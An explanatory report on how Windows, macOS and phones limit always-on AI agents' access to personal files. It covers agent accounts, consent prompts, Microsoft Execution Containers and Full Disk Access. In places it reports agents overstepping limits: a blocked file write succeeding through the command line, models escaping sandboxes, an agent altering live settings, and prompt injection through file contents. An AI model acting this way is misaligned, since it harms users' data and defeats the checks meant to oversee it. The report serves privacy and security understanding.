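# Always-On Operating System Agents with Access to Personal Files

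## What is an always-on operating system agent, and why does it need personal files?

An always-on operating system agent is software that carries out tasks on a person's computer or phone and can keep working while the person does something else. It is built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, says an agent differs from a chatbot because it does things for people instead of just talking with them. A chatbot's model writes an answer and stops. In an agent, a surrounding program carries out the step the model chooses, such as opening a folder or sending a message, and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step.

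Built-in agents come with the operating system. Windows includes Microsoft's Copilot, and Apple's 2026 systems include Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant. People install other agents themselves, such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and Meta's Muse. Both kinds can reach files, calendars and other apps through a connector, a program that lets an agent use one app, data source or system tool. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes Windows connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such links. Without a connector, an agent can still use an app by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling.

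### What "always-on" can mean

The phrase covers three separate things, and a product can have one without the others.

"Always-on" can refer to an agent's permission to access files. In test versions of Windows 11, a user can set an agent's file access to "Allow always", which lets the agent open Documents, Pictures and four other personal folders whenever a task requires it. The permission stays in the settings even when no agent is running, possibly long after the user has forgotten the task that prompted it.

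"Always-on" can also refer to a process that keeps running. Copilot Actions, the Windows test feature in which Copilot works on local files, runs in its own Windows session alongside the user's, though the user starts each task by hand. Microsoft lists as a known issue that Windows will not go to sleep while Copilot has active conversations. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, reports that Microsoft hosts Autopilot, its agent for office workers, in the cloud, where it has an identity and a memory separate from the user's and keeps working when the user is away, even if the laptop is closed.

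"Always-on" can also mean that an agent starts tasks without a fresh request. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe agents that stay resident for days or weeks, idle until an outside event triggers a burst of planning and action. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOS*, give an example of a rule that a user might state once: whenever the finance director emails a PDF invoice, extract the total, check it against the budget spreadsheet and draft a payment authorisation. This meaning matters most for privacy because the agent can open files when nobody is at the screen. Copilot's new Home page is not always-on in this sense, because, as Spataro (2026) describes it in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, it suggests what Copilot can help with rather than starting the work.

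In late 2026, always-on operating system agents with access to personal files exist mainly as software that people install themselves. Autopilot began to reach members of Microsoft's early-access Frontier programme only on 17 November. In October, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) reported that Copilot was due to start using local data "in the coming months". *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory* (Nová) reports that Microsoft plans to let Copilot access local files and recent activity, move files and change settings on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with hardware for running AI models.

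### How operating systems limit programs

Operating systems already restrain software in several ways. User accounts separate one person's files from another's. An access control list, attached to a file or folder, records which accounts may read or change it. A sandbox confines a program to its own area of the disk and a short list of other resources. A permission prompt asks the user for approval before a program opens something sensitive, such as the photo library.

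These are based on the rule of least privilege, which is that a program should get only the access its current task requires. Apple has recently taken a step toward this. The test version of macOS 27.3 lets an app ask for particular sensitive folders, according to Pandey (2026) in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The alternative, Full Disk Access, opens most of a Mac's protected data at once.

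All these controls determine which files a program may open, but not what it does with them afterwards. That is tolerable for ordinary software because the developer fixed its behaviour in advance. If a photo editor does something other than edit photos, an expert can examine the code to find out why. An agent's model chooses each step as it goes, so the permission that lets it sort receipts may also let it rename or delete them. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to "clean up my workspace" and loses project files because the agent misunderstands the request, even though it stays within its permissions.

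The other difficulty is that the maker's rules, the user's request and the contents of an opened file all reach one model, which cannot distinguish between them (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Ring-0 by Default*). A sentence in a receipt can therefore act as a command, and an attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

Li and colleagues looked in agents for counterparts to 116 standard mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven had a full equivalent and 65 had none, and most of those 65 were protections. They also ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the command line because the check applied only to that tool.

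These are developers' tools, and the result does not apply directly to Copilot. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions runs under an account separate from the user's. The "Ring 0" in the paper's title is also a slight overstatement, since it refers to the processor mode for the core of the operating system, which an agent with the user's authority does not have. This difference hardly matters for personal files, because the user's authority is enough to read and delete them.

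Strict limits are possible despite both difficulties. Sharma and Shah would treat the model's output as a proposal that predictable code outside the model checks, carries out and records. Under Microsoft's principles for Windows agents, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound" and should never exceed those of the user who started it. A setting called "Allow always" is hard to reconcile with the requirement that privileges be time bound.

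### One request from start to finish

When a user types "find last year's tax receipts and email them to my accountant", the data that leaves the computer depends on which step the agent is performing and, above all, on where the model runs.

| Step | What can leave the computer | Who outside could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Nothing | No one |
| File search | Nothing, if the index and the model are local; otherwise the request and the names of likely files | The company that runs the model |
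| Reading | Nothing, while software on the computer extracts the text | No one |
| Passing text to a local model | Nothing | No one |
| Passing text to a cloud model | The text of every file the agent opened, sometimes with images of the screen | The company that runs the model and its hosting provider, unless technical safeguards prevent it |
| Memory and logs | Conversation history, if it syncs or sits in the cloud | The service provider, and anyone who gets into the account |
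| Action | The receipts | The email providers and the recipient, right or wrong |

Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) describes a Windows test version in which the user selects "Take Action" and can attach a file or folder. Attaching a single folder of receipts keeps the agent's access narrow. A user whose receipts are scattered has to let the agent search for them, and Windows then asks for consent to access the personal folders.

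The agent can search an index, a catalogue that the system builds beforehand. MacRumors reports that Siri's index covers emails, texts, files, photos and notes. It is a semantic index, meaning that it matches what an item is about and not only the words in its name. An agent without such an index lists a folder's contents and opens whatever looks likely. It needs broad access because it can't be sure which files are relevant until it reads them. A receipt, for example, may be a scan with a number for a name. While looking for it, the agent will also read files it doesn't need, perhaps a letter from the bank or a pharmacy bill for the wrong year.

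Once the agent has the text, the surrounding program passes it to the model. If the model runs on the computer, the receipts stay there for now. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* gives this as a reason for local processing, along with speed and less reliance on a connection. The obstacle is that large models need a lot of memory. According to Millward, the Surface laptop Microsoft advertises as able to run models of more than 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) starts at $2,599. In June 2026, Microsoft announced a smaller model, Aion 1.0 Plan, meant to let an agent work entirely on the device.

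Software will increasingly choose where a request runs. Microsoft (2026), in *Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, promises "intelligent routing" between local and cloud models, and Jaloza (2026), in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, describes the same plan for Microsoft's coding assistant. Two similar requests could then run in different places, and a user could not tell unless the software showed where each one ran.

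Apple divides the work between the device and servers that it calls Private Cloud Compute. According to Apple (2026), those servers do not store a user's personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and outside experts can verify this. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the Private Cloud Compute models built on Google's Gemini run in Google Cloud. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features* that Apple has added a popup for features that send data there. Apple's promise covers who can read the data and whether it is stored, but does not guarantee that the receipts will stay on the phone.

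Some data remains after an agent finishes a task. Miller reports in *macOS 27 Golden Gate adds a new Siri app for Mac* (2026) that the Siri app on the Mac keeps conversations that sync. Starting with iOS 27, Apple also asks users to let it train its AI on their Siri data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). Sharma and Shah want a log of what the agent observed, what it proposed, which rule allowed it, which tool ran and what resulted. Such a log would help anyone investigating a mistake, but for the tax request it would also amount to a list of someone's financial documents.

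Sending the email is the only step where the user wants data to leave the device. The agent first needs the accountant's address, which it can get through a connector to the user's contacts. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Makes Every Windows 11 PC an AI Copilot Hub* gives the example of asking Copilot for "Mary's email address". If the contact list has two Marys, the agent may send the receipts to the wrong one, and running the model locally doesn't prevent that.

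Copilot Actions lets users check progress, review past steps and take over, which helps if they are watching. Microsoft's stated goal for Windows agents is that users approve every query for their data and every action. But its October post describes agents that run around the clock, "often without someone watching every step", and an agent cannot run that way if a user must approve each query and action.

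### Other software that reads every file

Many programs already read more files than an agent would. Desktop search reads them to build an index, but it returns a list, and a person decides what to open. Microsoft distinguishes between finding files and letting an AI process them. *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) states that the new taskbar search finds files without giving Copilot access to their content. Copilot's home page likewise lists recent files without uploading them, and Copilot has permission to process a file only if the user attaches and sends it, according to Microsoft's August post in the *Copilot on Windows* series (2025).

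Antivirus software inspects nearly everything, often with higher privileges than any agent has. But it looks for signs of malicious code and has few responses, such as blocking or quarantining a file. Backup software copies files without interpreting them. Cloud sync uploads whole folders, so a person who syncs Documents has already sent a provider far more than the tax request would.

An agent may therefore send less data off the computer than any of the others. But unlike them, it can change what it does next because of the contents of one file, and no one has listed in advance everything it might do.

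### The case for granting access

Vendors justify these agents by the chores they can do. Microsoft's examples include organising files, scheduling meetings, sorting photos and extracting information from PDFs. It has also shown Copilot diagnosing a fault on a PC. Endicott (2026), in *Copilot is about to become Windows 11's AI tech support*, welcomes this as a replacement for searching support forums. An assistant that can see only one app at a time is little use for tasks that involve several. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, makes this point about Apple, whose assistant now needs deep access to personal data that the company spent years walling off.

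Help for people with disabilities is potentially the strongest part of the case for these agents, and the vendors' examples undersell it. Microsoft's *Introducing a new generation of Windows experiences* (2025) presents an agent in the Settings app that responds to requests such as "my mouse pointer is too small" or "how to control my PC by voice", and changes the setting with the user's permission. That is useful, but it requires no access to documents. A better argument is that someone who is blind or has limited use of their hands, and finds opening twenty PDFs in turn slow or painful, could use one spoken sentence instead. This is plausible, but Microsoft's examples do not measure the benefit.

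Evidence of use in 2026 comes mostly from enthusiasts who installed the agents themselves. MK describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who uses OpenClaw to summarise the previous day's important emails and is building a module to track when groceries expire. A discussion thread for Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, listed 276 uses by May. One contributor reported a trading bot that turned $100 into $216 in 48 hours. The people who post these reports are seldom those whose agent lost money or deleted a folder, so the reports show what is possible rather than typical.

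Millward reports Microsoft's own, much larger figure of more than two trillion local AI computations a month on Windows PCs. That total covers features such as search, imaging and video calls, but it does not show how many agents open people's documents.

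## How does Windows 11 give agents access to personal folders?

Windows 11 gives an agent its own account and lets that account access some of the owner's folders. When Microsoft announced the design on 16 October 2025, it said people would share files with an agent's account as they already do with family or coworkers. Microsoft introduced the mechanism in test versions of Windows, which volunteers called Windows Insiders install. Copilot Actions is the built-in agent that uses it.

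### From the setting to an open folder

Agents in Windows 11 can't access personal folders until an administrator turns on "Experimental agentic features" on the AI Components page of the Settings app. On a home PC, the administrator is usually whoever set the machine up. The setting is off by default and applies to every account on the device, so a parent who turns it on to try Copilot Actions also turns it on for any children with accounts. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* quotes the text beside the switch, which did not mention files: "When this setting is on, agents can use Windows agentic features."

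Microsoft calls the setting a security feature with "no AI capabilities on its own". That description is fair but incomplete. The setting restricts the agent by giving it a separate account, without which it would run as the user and could open whatever the user can open. But the setting also makes file access possible, because Copilot Actions cannot work on local files until it is on.

With the setting on, Windows can create a separate agent account for each agent. This is a standard account without administrator rights. Windows also creates an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop, where the agent can open apps while the user does something else. Anything the agent opens there runs under its agent account, so Windows can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

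A user's files are stored in a profile folder, such as C:\Users\Anna, and the agent account starts with only limited access to it. The agent can request access to the six known folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. If the user agrees, Windows gives the agent account permission to read and write there, and the user can inspect the change in each folder's access control settings. According to Microsoft's description, this also applies to known folders the user has moved, for example to a second drive.

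This check is stronger than a rule built into one of the agent's tools, the kind that failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, because Windows applies an access control list to every program that runs under the account.

Developers can register connectors in the Windows On-Device Registry, Microsoft's name for a catalogue of the connectors on a computer. This support entered public preview in November 2025, according to a Microsoft notice to administrators reproduced by Itelio. Windows prompts the user for permission before an agent can run registered connectors, and since December 2025 it has kept them inside the agent workspace by default. Without this containment, a connector running as the user could fetch a file that the agent's own account cannot open.

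### What an agent reaches without a folder prompt

The folder prompt covers less than a user might assume. Test versions with the December 2025 controls behave as follows unless the user changes the settings:

| What the agent tries to use | What Windows does |
|---|---|
| The six known folders | Asks the user |
| Other private parts of the user's profile | Refuses, unless the user gives access |
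| Folders open to all authenticated users | Allows it without asking |
| Apps installed for all users | Allows it without asking |
| Apps installed only for another account | Keeps them from the agent |
| Registered connectors | Asks the user |

"Authenticated users" means everyone who signs in to the computer with an account, including agents. Microsoft's example of a folder open to this group is the public user profile, which many families use to share photos. Windows also normally lets all authenticated users open any folder that someone creates at the top level of the C: drive, so a person who keeps tax papers in C:\Taxes may have exposed them more than if they were in Documents. Choosing "Never allow" for an agent does not protect C:\Taxes, because that setting covers only the six known folders.

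An agent runs apps under its own account, so a browser in the agent workspace should open without the user's saved passwords and logins, which are normally stored in the user's profile. If the user signs in to a website so that the agent can finish a task, the agent can then act there as the user. Users can keep an app away from agents by installing it for particular users instead of for everyone.

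Browsers and mail programs usually keep their data in the private parts of the profile outside the six folders, so keeping agents out of those parts is probably the most valuable limit in the design. The limit is easy to overlook because the prompts cover only the folders that Windows can open to agents.

### A second session, not a second computer

A full virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own copy of an operating system. A layer called a hypervisor isolates it from the real computer. Windows Sandbox, for example, runs a clean, temporary copy of Windows and deletes it when the user closes the sandbox. The sandbox can't access files on the real computer unless someone shares them.

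The agent workspace is lighter because the agent and the user share the installed apps and one running copy of Windows, including its core, the kernel. They have separate sessions, as two people do when one stays signed in while the other uses the PC. As a result, Windows may warn that "Someone else is still using this PC" if a user tries to shut down while Copilot Actions is working, which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

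Microsoft says it uses a session rather than a virtual machine for efficiency. A session needs fewer resources for common operations, and its use of memory and processor time rises and falls with the agent's activity. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), separate sessions still isolate the desktop, clipboard and input devices, among other things, so an agent in its own session cannot simply read what the user has just copied or type into the user's open windows.

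The agent's session has one less layer of protection than a virtual machine. Malicious code that exploited a flaw in the shared kernel could cross from the agent's session into the user's, whereas code in a virtual machine would normally have to defeat the hypervisor as well. Microsoft has committed to treating the workspace as a security boundary, which means it will fix ways of breaking through it as security flaws.

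For personal files, though, the folder permission matters more than whether the agent runs in a session or a virtual machine. An agent with write access to Documents could damage the files there just as badly from inside a virtual machine.

### How the consent prompts arrived

One principle in Microsoft's October 2025 announcement was that an agent would get access only to resources "you explicitly provide permission to, like your local files". The same post said that during the preview, Copilot Actions would have access to known folders "such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop or Pictures" and would need the user's authorisation only for data outside them. These statements conflict unless turning on the setting counts as explicit permission for the folders. Microsoft's first support page on the feature did not resolve this. It said agents "typically get access to known folders or specific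 shared folders", but did not list the folders or describe a prompt.

The feature began to reach Windows Insiders on 17 November. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported that build 26220.7262 included a switch for it, and that the feature would give agents access to users' most-used folders and let the agents run in the background all the time.

A few days earlier, a senior Microsoft executive had described Windows as becoming an "agentic OS", and the remark met "intense scrutiny on social media", according to 3DTested's *Microsoft's vision of AI-native Windows is becoming real*. Windows Latest also described the new switch as arriving amid an existing backlash against Copilot. Microsoft had already been through a dispute over Windows Recall, which stores frequent screenshots. So the anger was at least partly about where Windows was heading, and it started before anyone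 outside Microsoft had reported on the switch in a working build.

On 5 December Microsoft updated the support page. From preview build 26100.7344 on, the page explained, Windows asks for consent by default when an agent requests files in the known folders. Each agent also has its own page in Settings with three choices:

- "Allow Always" lets the agent open the six folders whenever it needs to.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt the user whenever the agent needs access to the folders.
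- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse the agent's requests.

A user can make different choices for Copilot and another agent, but each choice applies to all six folders. These choices don't let a user allow access to Downloads but not Documents, or let an agent read photos without also being able to change them.

The prompt and the per-agent choices are changes to the software, because Microsoft ties them to a build number. So is the move that put connectors inside the agent workspace. (The November build number looks higher than the December one, but the two belong to different lines of Windows, so a person checking a PC cannot just compare the figures.)

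Other parts of the plan only became clearer in December. Microsoft's October descriptions already included separate accounts for agents, separate permissions for each agent and visible changes to the access control settings. The agent account was therefore part of the plan from the start, rather than a safeguard added in December. The October descriptions also included access to the known folders, but the October post named four as examples, while the December page lists six and specifies both read and write access.

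It is unclear whether the backlash led Microsoft to add the new prompts. They appeared less than three weeks after the preview, but Microsoft may already have been working on them, since it had promised in October to add "more granular security and privacy controls" during the preview. In its note at the top of the page, Microsoft attributes the December update to support for connectors in the agent workspace and does not mention consent.

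The revised page also kept some of the older text, including a passage that says Windows grants read and write access to the six folders "when the setting is enabled" and advises people who want to limit that access to turn the whole setting off. The consent prompt is described a few lines later. The older passage probably applies to builds before 26100.7344, but Microsoft did not label it that way. A reader who stops before the description of the prompt will think the only options are full access and none.

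### The design against Microsoft's principles

Microsoft has published unusually specific principles for agents on Windows, so it is possible to check the design against them.

Microsoft wants every action of an agent to be "observable and distinguishable" from the user's, and giving the agent a separate account is a sound way to make its actions distinguishable. Microsoft also rules out giving an agent more privileges than the person who started it, and the agent account has no administrator rights.

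Microsoft's goal that users approve every query and action is harder to meet. Under "Allow Always", a user might approve access once while sorting holiday photos, and the agent may later open a bank statement without asking again. Defenders of the option could argue that standing approval is still approval, and that people already give it when they let a phone app use the camera. Asking about every file is also tiresome, and users who see too many prompts stop reading them.

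Both replies have some merit, but neither reconciles the option with Microsoft's rule that privileges be granular and time bound. "Ask every time" comes closer to being time bound but is just as broad, because each prompt still covers the whole group of folders. Microsoft could fix much of this without giving up convenience by letting users grant access to a single folder, or grant access that expires when a task ends.

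Microsoft also says that agents must access sensitive information, such as credit card data, only in specific contexts that the user has authorised. Folder permissions cannot enforce this because they apply to files regardless of their content. An agent that can open a recipe in Documents can also open a scanned passport stored there.

Supervision depends on Copilot as much as on Windows. In its October post, Microsoft promised only that Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions or important decisions. An agent could therefore delete files without asking again if the software does not classify the deletion as sensitive. The principles also call for logs that Windows can check against a tamper-evident record. However, Microsoft says only that Windows "should be able to" do this, and its instructions for users do not explain where to find such a log.

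As another safeguard, Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that it can later block any that are malicious or badly behaved. A signature is good evidence of where software came from, but it offers no protection when a properly signed agent misunderstands its task or follows an instruction hidden in a document.

The December prompts brought Windows closer to Microsoft's October promise that users would "explicitly provide permission," because an agent now has to ask for access to the known folders instead of getting it when the setting is turned on. However, each permission still covers too much.

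### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft has since built a second mechanism with much finer limits, called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). These are confined environments that can run an agent, or just the tools and code it uses. Microsoft released an early preview to developers in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October, as eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported. MXC can run agents from any developer, including agents that people install themselves.

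A developer or administrator first writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations the agent needs. MXC picks a suitable container and enforces the list while the agent runs. Microsoft keeps the policy outside the agent's control because "an agent cannot be its own security authority" (*Microsoft Execution Containers*, 2026), so neither the agent nor code that it writes can add to the list.

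The same post gives the example of a coding agent that must read and change a website's files to update it. The agent may also need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs, but it should not change them. It might do so anyway as the quickest way to finish, and break the live site. An MXC policy makes the settings read-only, so the attempt fails regardless of the model's decision.

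The policy is a short text file. Microsoft's documentation for the June preview includes a sample policy that lets a small program read the tools it needs and write only to temporary folders, with no outgoing network connection and a 30-second time limit. The three choices in Windows Settings are much less precise.

MXC can enforce a policy with different degrees of separation. Process isolation runs code in the user's own environment but blocks files and network addresses outside the policy. It is fast, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, uses it for model-generated code. Session isolation is similar to the agent workspace. The agent runs in its own Windows session under its own account, separate from the user's desktop and clipboard. In June Microsoft also planned very small virtual machines (micro-VMs) for riskier work, which would put a hypervisor between the agent and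 the user's data. It explained that research shows language models "developing capabilities around escaping sandboxes".

In June, these limits deserved very little trust. Microsoft warned that some of the policies its toolkit generated were "overly permissive" and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It said it would correct the policies before wider release. On Windows, the preview also had no way to deny access to a particular path. A developer who gave an agent access to Documents could not exclude a folder of medical letters inside it, and would instead have had to list each permitted subfolder. MXC's general availability implies that Microsoft now considers it fit for real use, but does not prove that the containers can withstand a determined attack.

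*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, on building agents without MXC: "Without it, nonstarter." Nvidia has an interest in MXC because its OpenShell software for running always-on agents builds on it.

For a home user, the larger limitation is that MXC offers protection only where a developer has adopted it. According to Microsoft's June post, OpenClaw already used it on Windows, and Hermes Agent was going to. An installed agent that uses neither MXC nor anything similar can run with the user's full authority, as other programs do. Developers can also adopt MXC for only part of an agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. The containers then confine the commands but not the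 program that issues them.

Most people will never write or see an MXC policy. Developers write the policies, or administrators do at work, where Microsoft's Intune management service has begun to offer them (Nair, 2026, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*). Home users depend on how narrowly the developer has limited the agent's access. Two of Microsoft's demonstrations suggest what a good policy looks like. In one, an app made with the coding service Replit tidies files in a folder the user has selected. In the other, an agent called Sai can run commands only in an allowed workspace, and MXC blocks writes outside it. People can understand a limit to one folder without knowing anything about containers.

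Even a well-written policy cannot stop an agent from overwriting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to change. If the agent runs in a container but its model runs in the cloud, the policy must also allow a network connection, and the text of files in that folder can leave the computer through it.

### The position in late 2026

Microsoft moved its containers out of preview before it clearly did the same for the agent workspace. In January 2026, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agentic experiences* (2026) still described the setting as part of preview builds, while Microsoft was promoting the workspace to developers. In June, Microsoft still called the setting "currently in preview" on its support page and promised finer controls before general release. It is unclear whether the setting has left preview since then, because general availability in the October announcement refers to MXC.

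Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* reported in spring that users would also be able to follow an agent's progress from the taskbar and get a notice when it finished. The feature was optional, off by default, and open to agents from companies other than Microsoft. It helps users supervise agents but does not change which files an agent can open.

In October, Microsoft had promised Copilot access to local files but had not yet delivered it, although some headlines suggested that Copilot had gained more. Chen (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, wrote that Copilot "can now organise files" but added that the features had no firm date. Microsoft had announced a new Copilot desktop app in September, in *Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, and Microsoft (2026) listed further changes to Home and Autopilot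 for Microsoft 365 customers on 30 October.

According to Chen's account of upcoming changes, code that Copilot writes and runs on the PC would run inside MXC. That would be a real safeguard for the generated code, but it may not cover Copilot's own reading of documents. Chen also says that Autopilot, which has so far worked from the cloud, would gain local context and the ability to act on the device. If Microsoft ships that, a built-in Windows agent will be able to work in the background for long periods with access to a person's own files.

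How much access an always-on agent gets will depend largely on the form of the permission. If Microsoft reuses the existing three choices, one click on "Allow Always" would give an agent that rarely stops running access to all six folders. Microsoft could also let people pick a single folder, as in the Replit demonstration. The phrase "with your permission" in its October announcement could describe either option.

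## How do macOS, iPhones and Android limit what an agent can read?

macOS, unlike Windows, has no separate account for agents. An agent that someone installs on a Mac, such as Claude or Muse, runs as that person, and macOS limits it with the same permissions it applies to every other app. iPhones and Android phones keep apps further apart, although Android also has permissions that let one app read what another displays.

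### Folder prompts on the Mac

Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. macOS asks separately for each location the first time an app tries to open it, so a user can let an agent into Downloads but keep it out of Documents, a choice the Windows settings don't offer. The permission covers both reading and changing files. It lasts until the user withdraws it under Files & Folders in the Privacy & Security settings, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* describes.

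A user can also pick a single file in an app's Open window, or drop it onto the app. macOS treats this as consent for that file and shows no prompt. For someone who already knows where the receipts are, this is the narrowest grant available on a Mac. The privacy settings do not list access given this way, so it is hard to review later (Tsai, *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*).

Apple's list of protected places leaves out many of the places where people keep files. For example, an app from outside the Mac App Store can normally open a folder called Taxes at the top level of someone's home folder without asking the user. (Apple requires App Store apps to run in a sandbox.) On Windows, a folder at C:\Taxes has much the same weakness.

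### Full Disk Access

In 2018, Apple extended its protections to the mail database, message history, Safari data and Time Machine backups, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018). The folder prompts do not cover this data, so an app has needed Full Disk Access to read it directly. Full Disk Access opens nearly all of it at once, along with every ordinary folder.

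An app cannot request Full Disk Access through a standard macOS prompt. It can only open the right page of System Settings and show its own instructions, and the user must grant the access manually. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, the Mac developer Tsai (2026) points out that most of the explanation a user reads therefore comes from the app seeking access, which may not be trustworthy. Afterwards, the user cannot see what the app did with that access.

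An agent can also get Full Disk Access without the user granting it to the agent itself. A command-line tool has no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS attributes its requests to the app that started it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) notes that many people therefore give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. A coding agent that they later start from Terminal has the same access.

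Users can turn Full Disk Access off with one switch. TechRepublic's *How to secure your Mac’s data via Full Disk Access settings* recommends turning it on for an occasional job and off again afterwards. That works for an uninstaller, but an always-on agent would be much less useful if it lost access between jobs.

The Full Disk Access switch on macOS may not always have worked. Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* relays one user's report from September 2023 that apps could still open the Mail folder after the user revoked their access. Apple closed the case without identifying a security issue. One old report is weak evidence about current Macs, but Tsai still hears from customers whose permission settings don't work properly, and some have had to reinstall macOS.

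### Several routes to one message

On a Mac, an agent that has been refused Full Disk Access cannot open the database where the Messages app stores texts. If a friend texts the user a front door code, the agent may still be able to read it in other ways.

One way is the accessibility permission, which Apple designed for assistive software such as screen readers, which have to read text and press buttons in other apps' windows. An agent with the same permission can read the code in the Messages window. Another way is screen recording, which gives an app a picture of whatever is on display, and a model can read text in a picture. A third is automation, which lets one app send commands to another and receive data back.

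The user has to approve each of these permissions and can withdraw it in Privacy & Security. Apple says it requires approval for accessibility and automation because they might otherwise circumvent its other protections. But a person who turns on accessibility so that an agent can click buttons may not realise that the agent can then also read their messages. The permissions control how an app gets information, and the same information is usually available in more than one way.

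In macOS 27.2, the accessibility permission is called "Device Control and Data Access" and is controlled by a single switch. Apple's description, quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), includes sending email, editing photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. In practice, this permission is at least as powerful as Full Disk Access, because an agent that can control any app can open a file and send it to someone.

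Screen recording alone reveals less, because it cannot show a file that nobody has opened. Apple has still tried hard to discourage it. In 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia made users reconfirm the permission every week and after each restart. Apple relaxed this to once a month before release. The columnist Ben Lovejoy, quoted by Tsai, called the repeated prompts a mistake that Apple must not make again with Full Disk Access.

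### Apple's notice of 2 October 2026

Apple explained why it was changing Full Disk Access in a notice to developers, *Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS*. It said that the permission "largely sidesteps" the Mac's privacy controls so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding. In communication apps, this also exposes the people users talk to. Apple expected the risks to "grow substantially" as agents become more capable, and said that users would in future be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action".

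The notice followed a public argument over whether a columnist had knowingly let Muse read his messages. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the notice didn't include a date or a design.

Developers objected most to the remark about backup apps. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called it "nonsense" and listed other apps that had the permission on one MacBook, including a file manager, a news reader, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a Madden NFL game. The objection matters because Apple could have used the remark to justify limiting the permission to backup apps.

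Tsai made a better argument, that Full Disk Access is too broad. All but one of his own apps use it, often to do things that macOS does not otherwise allow. His spam filter needs a user's mail but not their text messages, and macOS offered no way to grant access to the mail alone. People install Muse because they want an assistant that can find things in their mail or messages. If they can only share everything, a more frightening warning leaves them to choose between an unsafe assistant and no assistant.

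On 2 October, Apple only promised future controls, and in its follow-up on 16 November it stated that "All app permissions previously granted by users will remain in effect." An agent that received Full Disk Access in September therefore keeps it after the update unless the user removes it in the settings. Some reports wrongly claimed that stricter rules had already taken effect. For example, *Apple Fortifies macOS Full Disk Access Against AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), an article for Auton AI News, reported that from 2 October Apple required apps behaving as autonomous agents to get authorisation again.

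### What macOS 27.3 changes

The controls appeared in the second test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November and are not yet on most Macs. Apple issued a release candidate, normally the last version before public release, on 7 December, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases macOS 27.3 Golden Gate Release Candidate [Download]*.

The main improvement to Full Disk Access is that users can now limit it to the protected folders they select, and "Choose Folders" is the default button when they add an app. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, reports that users who click "Bypass System Protections" instead must click a red OK button for each type of data the app could reach, then turn the permission on, enter their password and confirm once more. Apps also no longer appear in the list by themselves, a change that Chawake (2026), in *macOS could make Full Disk Access harder for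 apps to get*, had found in test code, and users can no longer drag an app into the list.

Apple has split Device Control and Data Access into two parts. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) presents the change as a way to make clearer what users are permitting. One part, Accessibility, is now only for assistive technology, and developers need Apple's approval to offer it on the old terms. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for automation, including most agents. A user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. If the user removes the limits, the agent can see every window, including those in the background, and record every keystroke.

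These are probably the restrictions that Apple mentioned to Reuters in November. Apple referred to an operating-system update that limited the accessibility route and added permissions aimed at agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). The match is uncertain because macOS 27.3 was still in testing when Reuters published Apple's comment.

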